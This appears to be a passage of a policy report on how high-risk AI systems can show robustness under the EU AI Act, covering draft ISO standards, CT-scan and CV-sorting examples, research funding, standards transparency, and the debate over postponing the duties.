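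Part 3, on statistical methods, is the most relevant to a provider who has to run a test. Under the ISO (2025) draft, the organisation testing the system starts work before anyone builds it. The organisation describes the conditions in which the network will operate, lists the changes the network should withstand, and chooses metrics and thresholds. It then tests the network against each change separately where possible, and also against "meaningful combinations" of changes. Ten kinds of change give 45 possible pairs, so the choice of combinations matters a good deal.

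The draft offers several kinds of measurement, starting with the drop in performance under changed conditions. The software that flags bleeding on head CT scans found 94% of bleeds with one make of scanner and 81% with another, a drop of 13 percentage points.

A tester can also change individual inputs and count how often the output changes when it should not. The CV-sorting company's template test works this way. If 40 of 1,000 converted applications move substantially in the ranking, the failure rate is 4%. The tester does not need to know which applicants were the best, so this test costs far less than one that needs thousands of confirmed diagnoses. But software that consistently ranks good applicants too low would pass it.

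When failures are rare, the tester estimates the probability that the network violates a robustness requirement and compares it with a critical probability. Simulations can concentrate on the inputs most likely to cause failures, which reduces the number of trials needed. Unlike a formal proof, the estimate does not guarantee that no other failures exist.

The draft also suggests measuring how uncertain a network is about its outputs, and treats low uncertainty across all predictions as a sign of robustness. This is weaker evidence, because a network can have low uncertainty and still be wrong about scans from an unfamiliar machine. Two other methods, which are more theoretical, estimate how close inputs are to a change of decision or how complicated the network's outputs are. The draft limits their use to comparing models, so they could help a company choose between two networks but could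 not show that either is good enough.

After sale, the organisation has to regularly collect data from actual use and check it against the original thresholds. The draft also recommends checking a network when a developer adapts it to cheaper hardware with less precise arithmetic, since rounding can change the network's behaviour.

The organisation sets every threshold itself before the test, as under Article 9 of the Act, but the draft also requires it to justify its choice. If it had allowed a drop of 15 points, the CT software would count as robust to the change of scanner. The series also covers only neural networks, so it would not apply to hiring software built from decision trees.

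### One CT product under three sets of rules

Standards are interoperable here to the extent that one test or document serves several laws, sectors or countries. The CT software, for example, must meet both medical device law and the AI Act in the EU. If the company also wants to sell it in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would review it too.

| Evidence | EU medical device law | AI Act | United States | Can one version serve all three? |
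|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | ISO 13485 | EN 18286 | FDA rule that incorporates ISO 13485 | Mostly, with additions for the AI Act |
| Risk analysis | ISO 14971 | prEN 18228, still a draft | ISO 14971 | In part; the AI Act also covers fundamental rights |
| Performance on other scanners | Clinical evaluation | No draft on robustness | Performance data in the FDA application | The measurements can; patients and pass marks may differ |
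| Resistance to attacks | General security requirements | prEN 18282, still a draft | FDA cybersecurity guidance | Probably most of it |
| Plan for later changes to the model | Outside review of significant changes | No new assessment for changes planned from the start | The FDA can approve a plan in advance | In part |

The standards fit together best in quality management. The FDA has based its rule on ISO 13485 since February 2026, so a company that follows that standard already meets most of what Europe and the United States expect from a medical device maker. EN 18286 fits less well. According to Smith, the draft's annexes compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 and the general quality standard ISO 9001, neither of which is the standard that medical companies use.

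Risk analysis overlaps less because the laws define risk differently. ISO 14971 covers injury and damage to property or the environment, and the AI Act adds harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Even within prEN 18282, "risk" refers to harm, while "cybersecurity risk" refers to loss or disruption. The company can keep one file, but it has to assess more kinds of risk for the AI Act than for the FDA.

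The test on other scanners is the most expensive item because someone has to confirm every diagnosis. If European and American reviewers accept the same 300 scans with bleeding, a detection rate of 94% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 91% to 97%. If each group requires patients from its own region, the company needs 600 scans to give both the same precision. A common standard for the calculation would save some paperwork, but an agreement to accept the same scans would halve the number the company has to collect.

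In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended testing on data independent of the training data and reporting results for different groups of patients, with confidence intervals. It also listed data poisoning and model evasion among the threats to consider. The guidance resembles the European and ISO drafts and, like them, sets no general pass mark. But when a company claims equivalence to a product already on sale, American reviewers can compare the two, a comparison the AI Act does not include. If the existing product finds 92% of bleeds on scans from the third make of scanner, a company whose software finds 81% would have difficulty showing equivalence.

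NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework also recommends measuring reliability and robustness, but it applies to every sector. It would help the CT company organise its tests more than it would help an FDA reviewer judge the results.

The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announced a standard for that Act in November, but the Act excludes medical devices, so this company cannot use it to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty. CEN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a draft on computer vision numbered prEN 18281, describes how to measure the quality of a system's results for any kind of image. It can help the company choose a metric, but not decide how many missed bleeds are acceptable.

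A text that ISO and IEC share with Europe is the best way to cover several countries at once. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists one such text, ISO/IEC 23282, for evaluating language systems. But when the Commission finds an international standard unsuitable, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001, JTC 21 has to write a European one, which has no special status in the United States. The European standard fits the AI Act closely but reduces interoperability with other countries.

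### General standards, sector standards and a shared store of tests

Tamponi and colleagues proposed a way to combine general rules with detailed tests. Their plan has three parts:

- Horizontal standards set common terms, principles and minimum evidence for all AI systems.
- Sector-specific standards list the changes that matter in one field, explain their causes, and suggest when to test for them and how to reduce their effects.
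- A shared repository holds current test methods, benchmarks and experience from sandboxes. Providers can propose additions, and the standards bodies maintain it.

For the CT software, the horizontal standard would require the company to list relevant changes and justify its thresholds. A medical imaging standard would require the list to include scanner make, slice thickness and radiation dose. The repository would contain a test for slice thickness and perhaps a warning from another company that the test misses very small bleeds.

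The Commission's own researchers prefer fewer documents. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by Soler Garrido, de Nigris and colleagues, recommends a small number of horizontal requirements that are clear and prescriptive enough for practical use, with provisions for particular sectors only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can be both general and prescriptive enough, and point out that the Commission's formal request allows for more detail on particular fields.

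General standards have strong practical advantages. They are easier to maintain, and a company that sells the same image software to hospitals and factories can follow one text. Above all, JTC 21 is short of experts. After more than three years it has not produced a draft on robustness in general, so separate standards for each Annex III area would probably arrive long after the duties begin. Sector standards could also contradict each other, although Tamponi and colleagues think a common horizontal text would prevent this.

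Some current draft standards are divided by technology, with one for images and another for language. This helps testers choose suitable metrics but not thresholds, because a missed bleed on a medical scan and a missed scratch on a car door are both computer vision errors, though the first is much more serious.

The repository is probably the most promising part of the plan, because a test can go online within weeks without a vote on each entry. But its contents would only be informative, so using them would create no presumption of conformity. Providers would also be tempted to submit tests that their own products pass. A curator could guard against this by trying each test on several products before recommending it, which would take staff and money. The repository would also need upkeep. Tamponi and colleagues found that the OECD's existing catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI was out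 of date.

### Public money for standards work

The EU funds standards work partly through grants to the standards bodies and to four organisations that represent groups with less money than industry. On average, the consumer organisation ANEC receives €1.37 million a year, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000, the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000 and Small Business Standards €1.65 million. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year, roughly the size of one SecureAI grant, to cover standards for every kind of product.

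These grants give the organisations some influence. Small Business Standards leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. ECOS appears to follow the AI work without taking much part in the technical discussions. The organisations told evaluators that the length of the process and the cost of taking part remain obstacles.

The EU-funded StandICT.eu scheme gives fellowships to individual experts. Its *AI trustworthiness framework* lists three fellows as convenors (the people who lead the drafting) for the accuracy standard, and its *Artificial intelligence* lists another for EN 18286. Public money therefore reaches some of the people with the most influence over what the standards say. The average fellowship of about €8,000 pays for ten days of a consultant's time at €800 a day, but leading a draft for several years takes much longer.

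The EU also funds pre-normative research, which develops and compares test methods before a committee writes them into a standard. The Commission's Joint Research Centre does some of this work and has reviewed JTC 21's drafts. Other research projects can get free advice from standards experts through HSbooster, an EU-funded service that started in 2022. A team with a good robustness test could use the service to learn which committee to approach and how to join through a national standards body, though someone would still have to attend the meetings after the grant ends.

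It is hard to tell how often the results of funded projects reach the standards committees, but research certainly reaches them through published papers. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 describes CheckList, a 2020 method for testing language software, and Monte Carlo dropout, a 2016 method for estimating uncertainty. Both are older than the EU's calls on robust AI, and they appeared in the draft five and nine years after publication, respectively. A committee waiting for a particular test could adopt it much faster, but researchers whose project finishes in 2027 should not rely on that.

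Outsiders cannot reliably trace a test in the European drafts to a grant, because the working documents are confidential and JTC 21's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The delay may help some projects. Teams funded under the 2024 call "Explainable and Robust AI" can offer their methods while the robustness standard is still being prepared, which the original timetable would not have allowed.

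### The Ombudsman's request and paid access

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this confidentiality in July 2025. It argued that harmonised standards have legal effects, that the public should know who writes them, and that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

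The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes do not need the same openness. It added that publishing them could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also declined to extend its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to standard-setting, saying they would exclude companies that make AI systems and know how to test them.

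The Commission responded to the complaint about the balance of interests by citing a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This does not fully answer the complaint, because an independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, and a head count does not show who writes the standards. The Commission's point about expertise is stronger, since a committee without providers might well specify tests that nobody can run.

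In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho noted that the EU's highest court had ruled on access to finished standards but had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but she encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent and added a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the non-binding request on 27 November.

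More openness would be especially useful for robustness. If JTC 21 published its reasons for choosing or rejecting tests, researchers could see which problems it could not solve and work on those. Publishing every remark made in meetings might make company engineers less willing to describe their products' failures, but the committee could explain its decisions without identifying the engineers.

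A related dispute is over whether people should have to pay to read standards. The standards bodies hold the copyright and fund part of their work by selling them. In March 2024, in a case brought by the American non-profit Public.Resource.Org, the EU's highest court ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, which now include EN 18286, but does not accept that this duty covers drafts.

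Access to draft standards varies. DIN charges €149.80 for the 58-page draft on computer vision. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 from €76.70, while Greece's standards body has put the text of the same draft online for comment. A provider can afford these prices more easily than a doctoral student who needs several drafts. Tamponi and colleagues observed that researchers often use definitions of robustness other than the one in the standards because access is restricted. A publicly funded team may then spend three years measuring something slightly different from what the standards committee needs.

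## Whether the gaps call for more public money

Providers have no robustness standard, few agreed tests and, in several high-risk areas, hardly any pilots to learn from. One response would be a larger research budget. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The law requires providers to demonstrate that their systems are robust.
2. The methods they need do not yet exist.
3. Companies will not develop these methods, because a published test also benefits those who did not pay for it.
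4. Publicly funded researchers can develop them in time.

Even if all four premises are true, they don't justify a larger budget if the current one could cover the work. The premises also hold for only some tests.

### What an "appropriate" level demands

Opponents of extra funding can argue that the law never requires more than researchers already know how to do, because the "appropriate" level of robustness in Article 15 depends partly on the state of the art. On this view, a company that buys a language model is hardly at fault for failing to rule out a hidden trigger if nobody can do so.

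That answers the complaint that the law demands the impossible, but the provider still has to produce evidence. The CV-sorting company must test its software against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand. Because an authority may later decide that it chose badly, the company can't tell whether it has met even a lenient requirement.

The wording is also awkward for research funders, because research on more robust models raises what the law requires, while research on tests makes it cheaper to show compliance. Suppose the best available software finds 81% of bleeds on CT scans with thick slices, and a public project then publishes a cheap way to find 90%. Patients would benefit, but other providers would find it hard to defend 81% as appropriate and would have to catch up.

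### Missing methods and missing thresholds

The recital on postponing the high-risk duties, published on EUR-Lex, does not list a lack of research among the reasons for the delay. This supports the objection that the methods exist but agreement on how to use them is missing.

The objection is largely right for ordinary changes in conditions. The CV-sorting company already has its template test, but nobody has settled how many applicants may move in the ranking. More research on neural networks will not settle this, because the answer depends on how much arbitrariness people will accept in hiring.

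Measurements could narrow the disagreement, though. Suppose a public laboratory runs the template test on ten hiring products, and nine move between 1% and 3% of applicants while one moves 12%. A standards committee could set a limit of 5% without much controversy. NIST's comparisons of face recognition software are useful for a similar reason. But such testing is routine and uses a known method, so grant reviewers may not consider it original enough to fund.

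Other duties do lack reliable methods, notably those on poisoned models and new attacks. Most of the money from EU calls with robustness in their names has gone to research on attacks. That is a sensible way to solve open scientific problems, but a poor way to help most providers with their first conformity assessment. A larger budget with the same priorities would not resolve the template question.

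### Who pays for a test that everyone can use

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A published test procedure is a public good in this sense. If n companies would each save v by using a test that costs C to develop, then:

the test is worth developing if n × v > C, but a single company will pay for it only if v > C

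Suppose 200 companies sell recruitment software, and a test that costs €3 million would save each of them €50,000 in consultants' fees and repeated work, or €10 million in total. No company would spend €3 million on its own to save €50,000. If they shared the cost equally, each would pay €15,000 and be €35,000 better off, but a company that let the others pay would save the full €50,000.

The objection is that some companies gain more than others. A developer with hundreds of products might save €4 million and decide to pay for the whole test. Insurers sometimes pay too. American car insurers, for example, fund an institute that crash-tests new cars and publishes the ratings. Compliance firms can also sell testing. In *Trustworthy AI and the EU AI Act*, Byrne, Suárez-Cetrulo and colleagues (2025) put the worldwide market for AI governance and risk management at about $2.1 billion in 2023,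 and attributed the EU's notable share largely to companies preparing for the Act. That sum covers much more than robustness tests, and Byrne and colleagues found no independent data on the growth of trustworthy AI as a field.

Private money also affects which tests get developed. A large developer has a reason to favour a test that its own product passes. A compliance firm may earn more by keeping its method secret, but an authority that sees only the score cannot repeat the test. Insurers care about failures that lead to claims. A medical device that misses a bleed can lead to a large claim, while an applicant whom hiring software wrongly ranks low usually never finds out. Private funding is therefore more likely to produce good tests for medical devices than for hiring software.

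### What free compliance checkers leave out

Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, provide some evidence of what is available without public funding. Compliance checkers are mostly online questionnaires about an AI system that produce a list of the duties that apply to it. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. The researchers found 45 checkers and selected 12 that were accessible, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. They tested the eight of these that use questionnaires on six invented cases, including software for screening CVs, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

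Ten of the 12 checkers covered the rules on whether a system is high-risk, but only four covered Article 15. Two of the four were chatbots, which can mention almost any article if the user asks. The other two, both academic tools, were the only ones built mainly to examine technical evidence. One maps a language model's benchmark results to the Act's requirements, including resistance to cyberattacks, and the other compares a model's documentation with a checklist drawn from the law. One of the six commercial checkers covered Article 15.

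The answers were often unreliable or vague. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent. One chatbot wrongly classified a high-risk system as prohibited, but classified it correctly when the chatbot ran on a newer language model. In the questionnaire reports, an average of 65% of sentences contained a word such as "may" or "likely". Of the 220 sentences with a word like "must" or "should", 168 gave no instruction that a company could carry out. Tao and colleagues concluded that the checkers are useful only for early orientation and may give companies a false sense of compliance.

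These results fit the public-good argument, since the commercial tools mostly stop at the point where a provider would need evidence from tests. But the results don't prove it, because several of the firms also sell legal advice or compliance software, which the study did not assess. A free questionnaire may be little more than an advertisement for these, and companies may be willing to sell help with Article 15 that they don't offer for free.

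The market can probably supply people to run tests, at least for customers who can pay. It is less likely to supply shared test data, published procedures and comparisons between competing products. The public-good argument therefore supports public funding for test methods more strongly than discounts at testing facilities, which mainly benefit the company that receives them. The discounts need a different justification, such as helping small companies compete with large ones.

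### Research that ends after the duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems begin on 2 December 2027, a year from now. If the Commission adopted a new research topic this month and the process took as long as it did for SecureAI, the projects would end in mid-2031. New grants of the usual kind are therefore too slow to help with the first conformity assessments.

Some routes are faster than a new call for proposals. Current projects could write up a test procedure before their final report. The Commission's Joint Research Centre could compare existing tests, if it had the staff. A contract for a specific task, such as running the template test on ten hiring products, could take months rather than years.

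Late results also keep some value because the duties have no end date. If a test would be useful for ten years from December 2027 and arrives four years late, providers can still use it for six. It may become outdated sooner if recruitment software changes completely in the meantime. Results from larger grants would come too late to help providers in 2027, but timing is a much weaker objection to funding research for the 2030s.

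### How the EU replaced animal tests for cosmetics

The EU faced a similar situation with cosmetics. In 1993 it decided that from 1998 it would ban the sale of cosmetics with ingredients newly tested on animals. Alternative tests were not ready, so it postponed the ban to 2000 and then to 2002. In 2003 it adopted a new timetable, with a final deadline of 11 March 2013 for the tests that were hardest to replace.

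Public research did produce tests that regulators adopted. One of them shows whether a chemical becomes harmful to skin in sunlight. The Commission and the cosmetics industry developed and validated it together between 1992 and 1997, and the EU added it to its official test methods in 2000. A laboratory puts the chemical on two sets of mouse cells and exposes one set to artificial sunlight. It then calculates:

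factor = concentration that halves cell survival in the dark ÷ concentration that halves it in light

If halving cell survival takes 100 units of the chemical in the dark but only 10 in light, the factor is 10. A factor above 5 counts as a sign of harm. Robustness testing for high-risk AI lacks a written procedure with an agreed threshold like this one, which took eight years to get from the start of the project to the law. Software tests should be quicker to validate, because another laboratory can repeat them without growing cells.

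Tests for harm from repeated doses over a long period proved much harder to replace. The EU spent about €238 million on alternatives to animal testing between 2007 and 2011, according to the European Parliament. Around €198 million went to research projects, and the next largest share went to a permanent EU reference laboratory, EUbusiness reported. An earlier EUbusiness report put the EU's total contribution over 20 years at about €200 million, so the two totals must count different things. By the higher figure, the EU spent about €48 million a year, roughly two to four times as much as its recent calls on robust AI and related subjects have offered.

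The largest joint effort on repeated doses was SEURAT-1, for which the EU and the industry association Cosmetics Europe each paid €25 million. The call for proposals opened in June 2009 and research began in January 2011, according to SEURAT-1's own account. The five-year programme was therefore due to end more than two years after the ban took effect. Its partners aimed for a long-term research strategy, according to CORDIS, rather than a finished test by the deadline. When the programme closed, Cosmetics Europe said that "years" of work remained, according to The Rose Sheet's *SEURAT-1 Promising, But Still No Non-Animal Systemic-Toxicity Solution*.

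The European Commission (2011) had already acknowledged in a report to legislators that full replacement would not be possible by March 2013. This time the EU did not postpone the deadline. The Commission confirmed it on the day it fell due and promised further support for research. Cosmetics Europe later said the ban had harmed innovation.

The precedent gives some support to both sides. Public money paid for usable tests where the science was tractable, but tens of millions of euros a year did not produce the hardest ones on schedule. The precedent also shows that a government can keep a deadline when tests are missing, if it is willing to let companies bear the consequences. A company that could not prove a new ingredient safe without animals had to leave it out, and consumers lost little. Keeping diagnostic software out of a hospital could lead to deaths, so the comparison is more convincing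 for CV-sorting software than for medical devices.

### Larger budgets, better targets, fees or later duties

| Remedy | Possible effect before December 2027 | Who bears the cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger research budgets | Small, because new projects would end around 2031 | Taxpayers | Projects may again produce better models but no tests |
| The same budget, better directed | Comparisons of existing tests; procedures from current projects | Researchers whose topics lose money | Someone has to decide which tests matter and track the results |
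| Fees or co-funding | Small, unless companies contribute voluntarily | Providers and their customers | Companies that pay may influence the test |
| Later or lighter duties | More time to prepare, which the EU has already granted | People whom untested systems misjudge or injure | No guarantee that the tests will be ready by the new date |

The European Court of Auditors wanted the EU to invest more in AI and to target the money better, without favouring either. Its audit did not cover the AI Act. The Court found that monitoring was weak, which is a reason to improve the targeting first, because otherwise nobody will know whether the extra money produced any tests.

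The case for more public money depends on how many tests are needed and what each one costs. As a rough estimate, if a usable test costs €3 million, one for each of the eight Annex III areas would cost €24 million, about two years of funding for the EU calls named for robustness. The Commission could pay for that by changing its priorities. If each test costs €15 million, the total is €120 million, or ten years of those calls, and the case for a larger budget is much stronger. One test per area would also be too few, since hiring software alone has to handle new templates, other languages and hidden keywords.

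Co-funding would address the problem of companies waiting for others to pay. SEURAT-1 shows that an industry will pay half when a ban threatens its products. But cosmetics companies already had a trade association and a common problem, whereas makers of exam software have little in common with makers of border-control systems. The auditors found that the Commission had not significantly increased private co-financing of AI research. A compulsory fee on high-risk systems could raise money from all providers, but it would need new legislation and would burden small companies most unless it was based on sales. In either case, someone other than the companies that pay should choose the threshold.

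The EU has also lightened some duties, for instance where product law already gives equivalent protection. Guidance is another cheap form of relief. The Commission must publish guidelines for products such as medical devices by 1 August 2027, and a voluntary template for monitoring AI systems after sale by 2 September 2027. Both will save companies some paperwork, but neither is a robustness test.

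### The case for postponement

In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. RCR Wireless News' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, Philips and Siemens Energy among their companies. The executives accepted the Act's aims but called the EU's rules unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. The Commission was not yet willing to grant a general delay, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*, but it proposed one that November.

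Small companies have a stronger argument. In its letter *Help Europe Lead in AI*, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance asked the Commission to wait at least until August 2027 or six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were working, whichever was later. Large companies can pay lawyers to manage the uncertainty, but the Alliance wrote that small ones have to either guess what compliance means, and risk expensive mistakes, or stop developing products.

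Suppose a small provider pays €60,000 for robustness tests in 2026, and a standard published in 2028 calls for different ones. The provider would have to pay again or explain why its own tests were good enough. Authorities would receive files based on different metrics and would struggle to compare them. Applying the legal requirements later would avoid much of this waste, provided that the standard is published first.

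The Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they remove the condition that mattered most to the Alliance. The duties for Annex III systems will probably begin without a robustness standard, so small companies will face the same problem sixteen months later.

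Other critics of the Act think postponement does too little. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), called the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they largely keep what she considers excessive demands on high-risk systems. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that companies and trade bodies found the EU's wider simplification drive too slow, costly and complicated.

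### The case against postponement

A few days after the chief executives' letter, 43 organisations and nine individual experts replied with EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They argued that industry was mainly responsible for the late standards it was citing as a reason for delay. If so, postponement would reward the companies that caused the problem. The Commission has largely blamed a shortage of technical expertise, and outsiders can't easily check either account while the committee's documents are confidential. The consumer organisation ANEC signed the letter and has experts in the working groups, so it could observe the process closely, but it also has a position to defend.

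Several of the same organisations criticised the final law in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. They pointed out that employers, police forces and health services already use AI systems, so a delay leaves people unprotected now. They also objected that the EU had not done a proper impact assessment, and warned that powerful companies could start treating the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

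The harm can outlast the sixteen-month postponement, because providers may keep selling unchanged systems that reached the market before the duties began. Software exempt from those duties could still be sorting applicants in 2031.

The EU's board of data protection authorities and its data protection supervisor (EDPB and EDPS, 2026) asked lawmakers to minimise delays and to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, they also warned that movable dates could undermine legal certainty. The dates have since been fixed, which addresses that objection.

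This suggestion is the hardest for supporters of a general delay to answer. Most of the 87 obligations on high-risk systems require a process or a document. A company can keep logs, or let a recruiter overrule a ranking, without any new method for testing robustness. Lawmakers could have postponed Article 15 and a few other technical duties and left the rest on schedule. Supporters of the delay can reply that two rounds of compliance cost more than one, and that many national authorities were not ready to enforce even the simplest duties.

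### What each side would have to show

Supporters of larger budgets would have to name the missing tests, estimate the cost of each, find a standards committee or authority that wants to use them, and explain why the Commission could not pay for them by changing its priorities. A general appeal for research on trustworthy AI would not be enough. Those who think redirecting existing funds is enough should be able to point to a redirected project that produced a test a standards committee has adopted.

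Supporters of postponement have to show that the extra time is producing standards and competent authorities. A draft robustness standard in public enquiry by the summer of 2027 would be good evidence. If there is still no draft by then, their argument would justify another delay. The EU postponed its first cosmetics ban twice on similar grounds.

Opponents of the delay would have to show that the duties would have prevented real failures. An authority could run the template test on twenty hiring products first sold in 2027 and twenty first sold in 2029. If the later products handle new templates no better, despite two more years of technical progress, the delay probably did less harm than opponents feared. If they handle them much better, the authority would still have to work out how much of the improvement came from the law.
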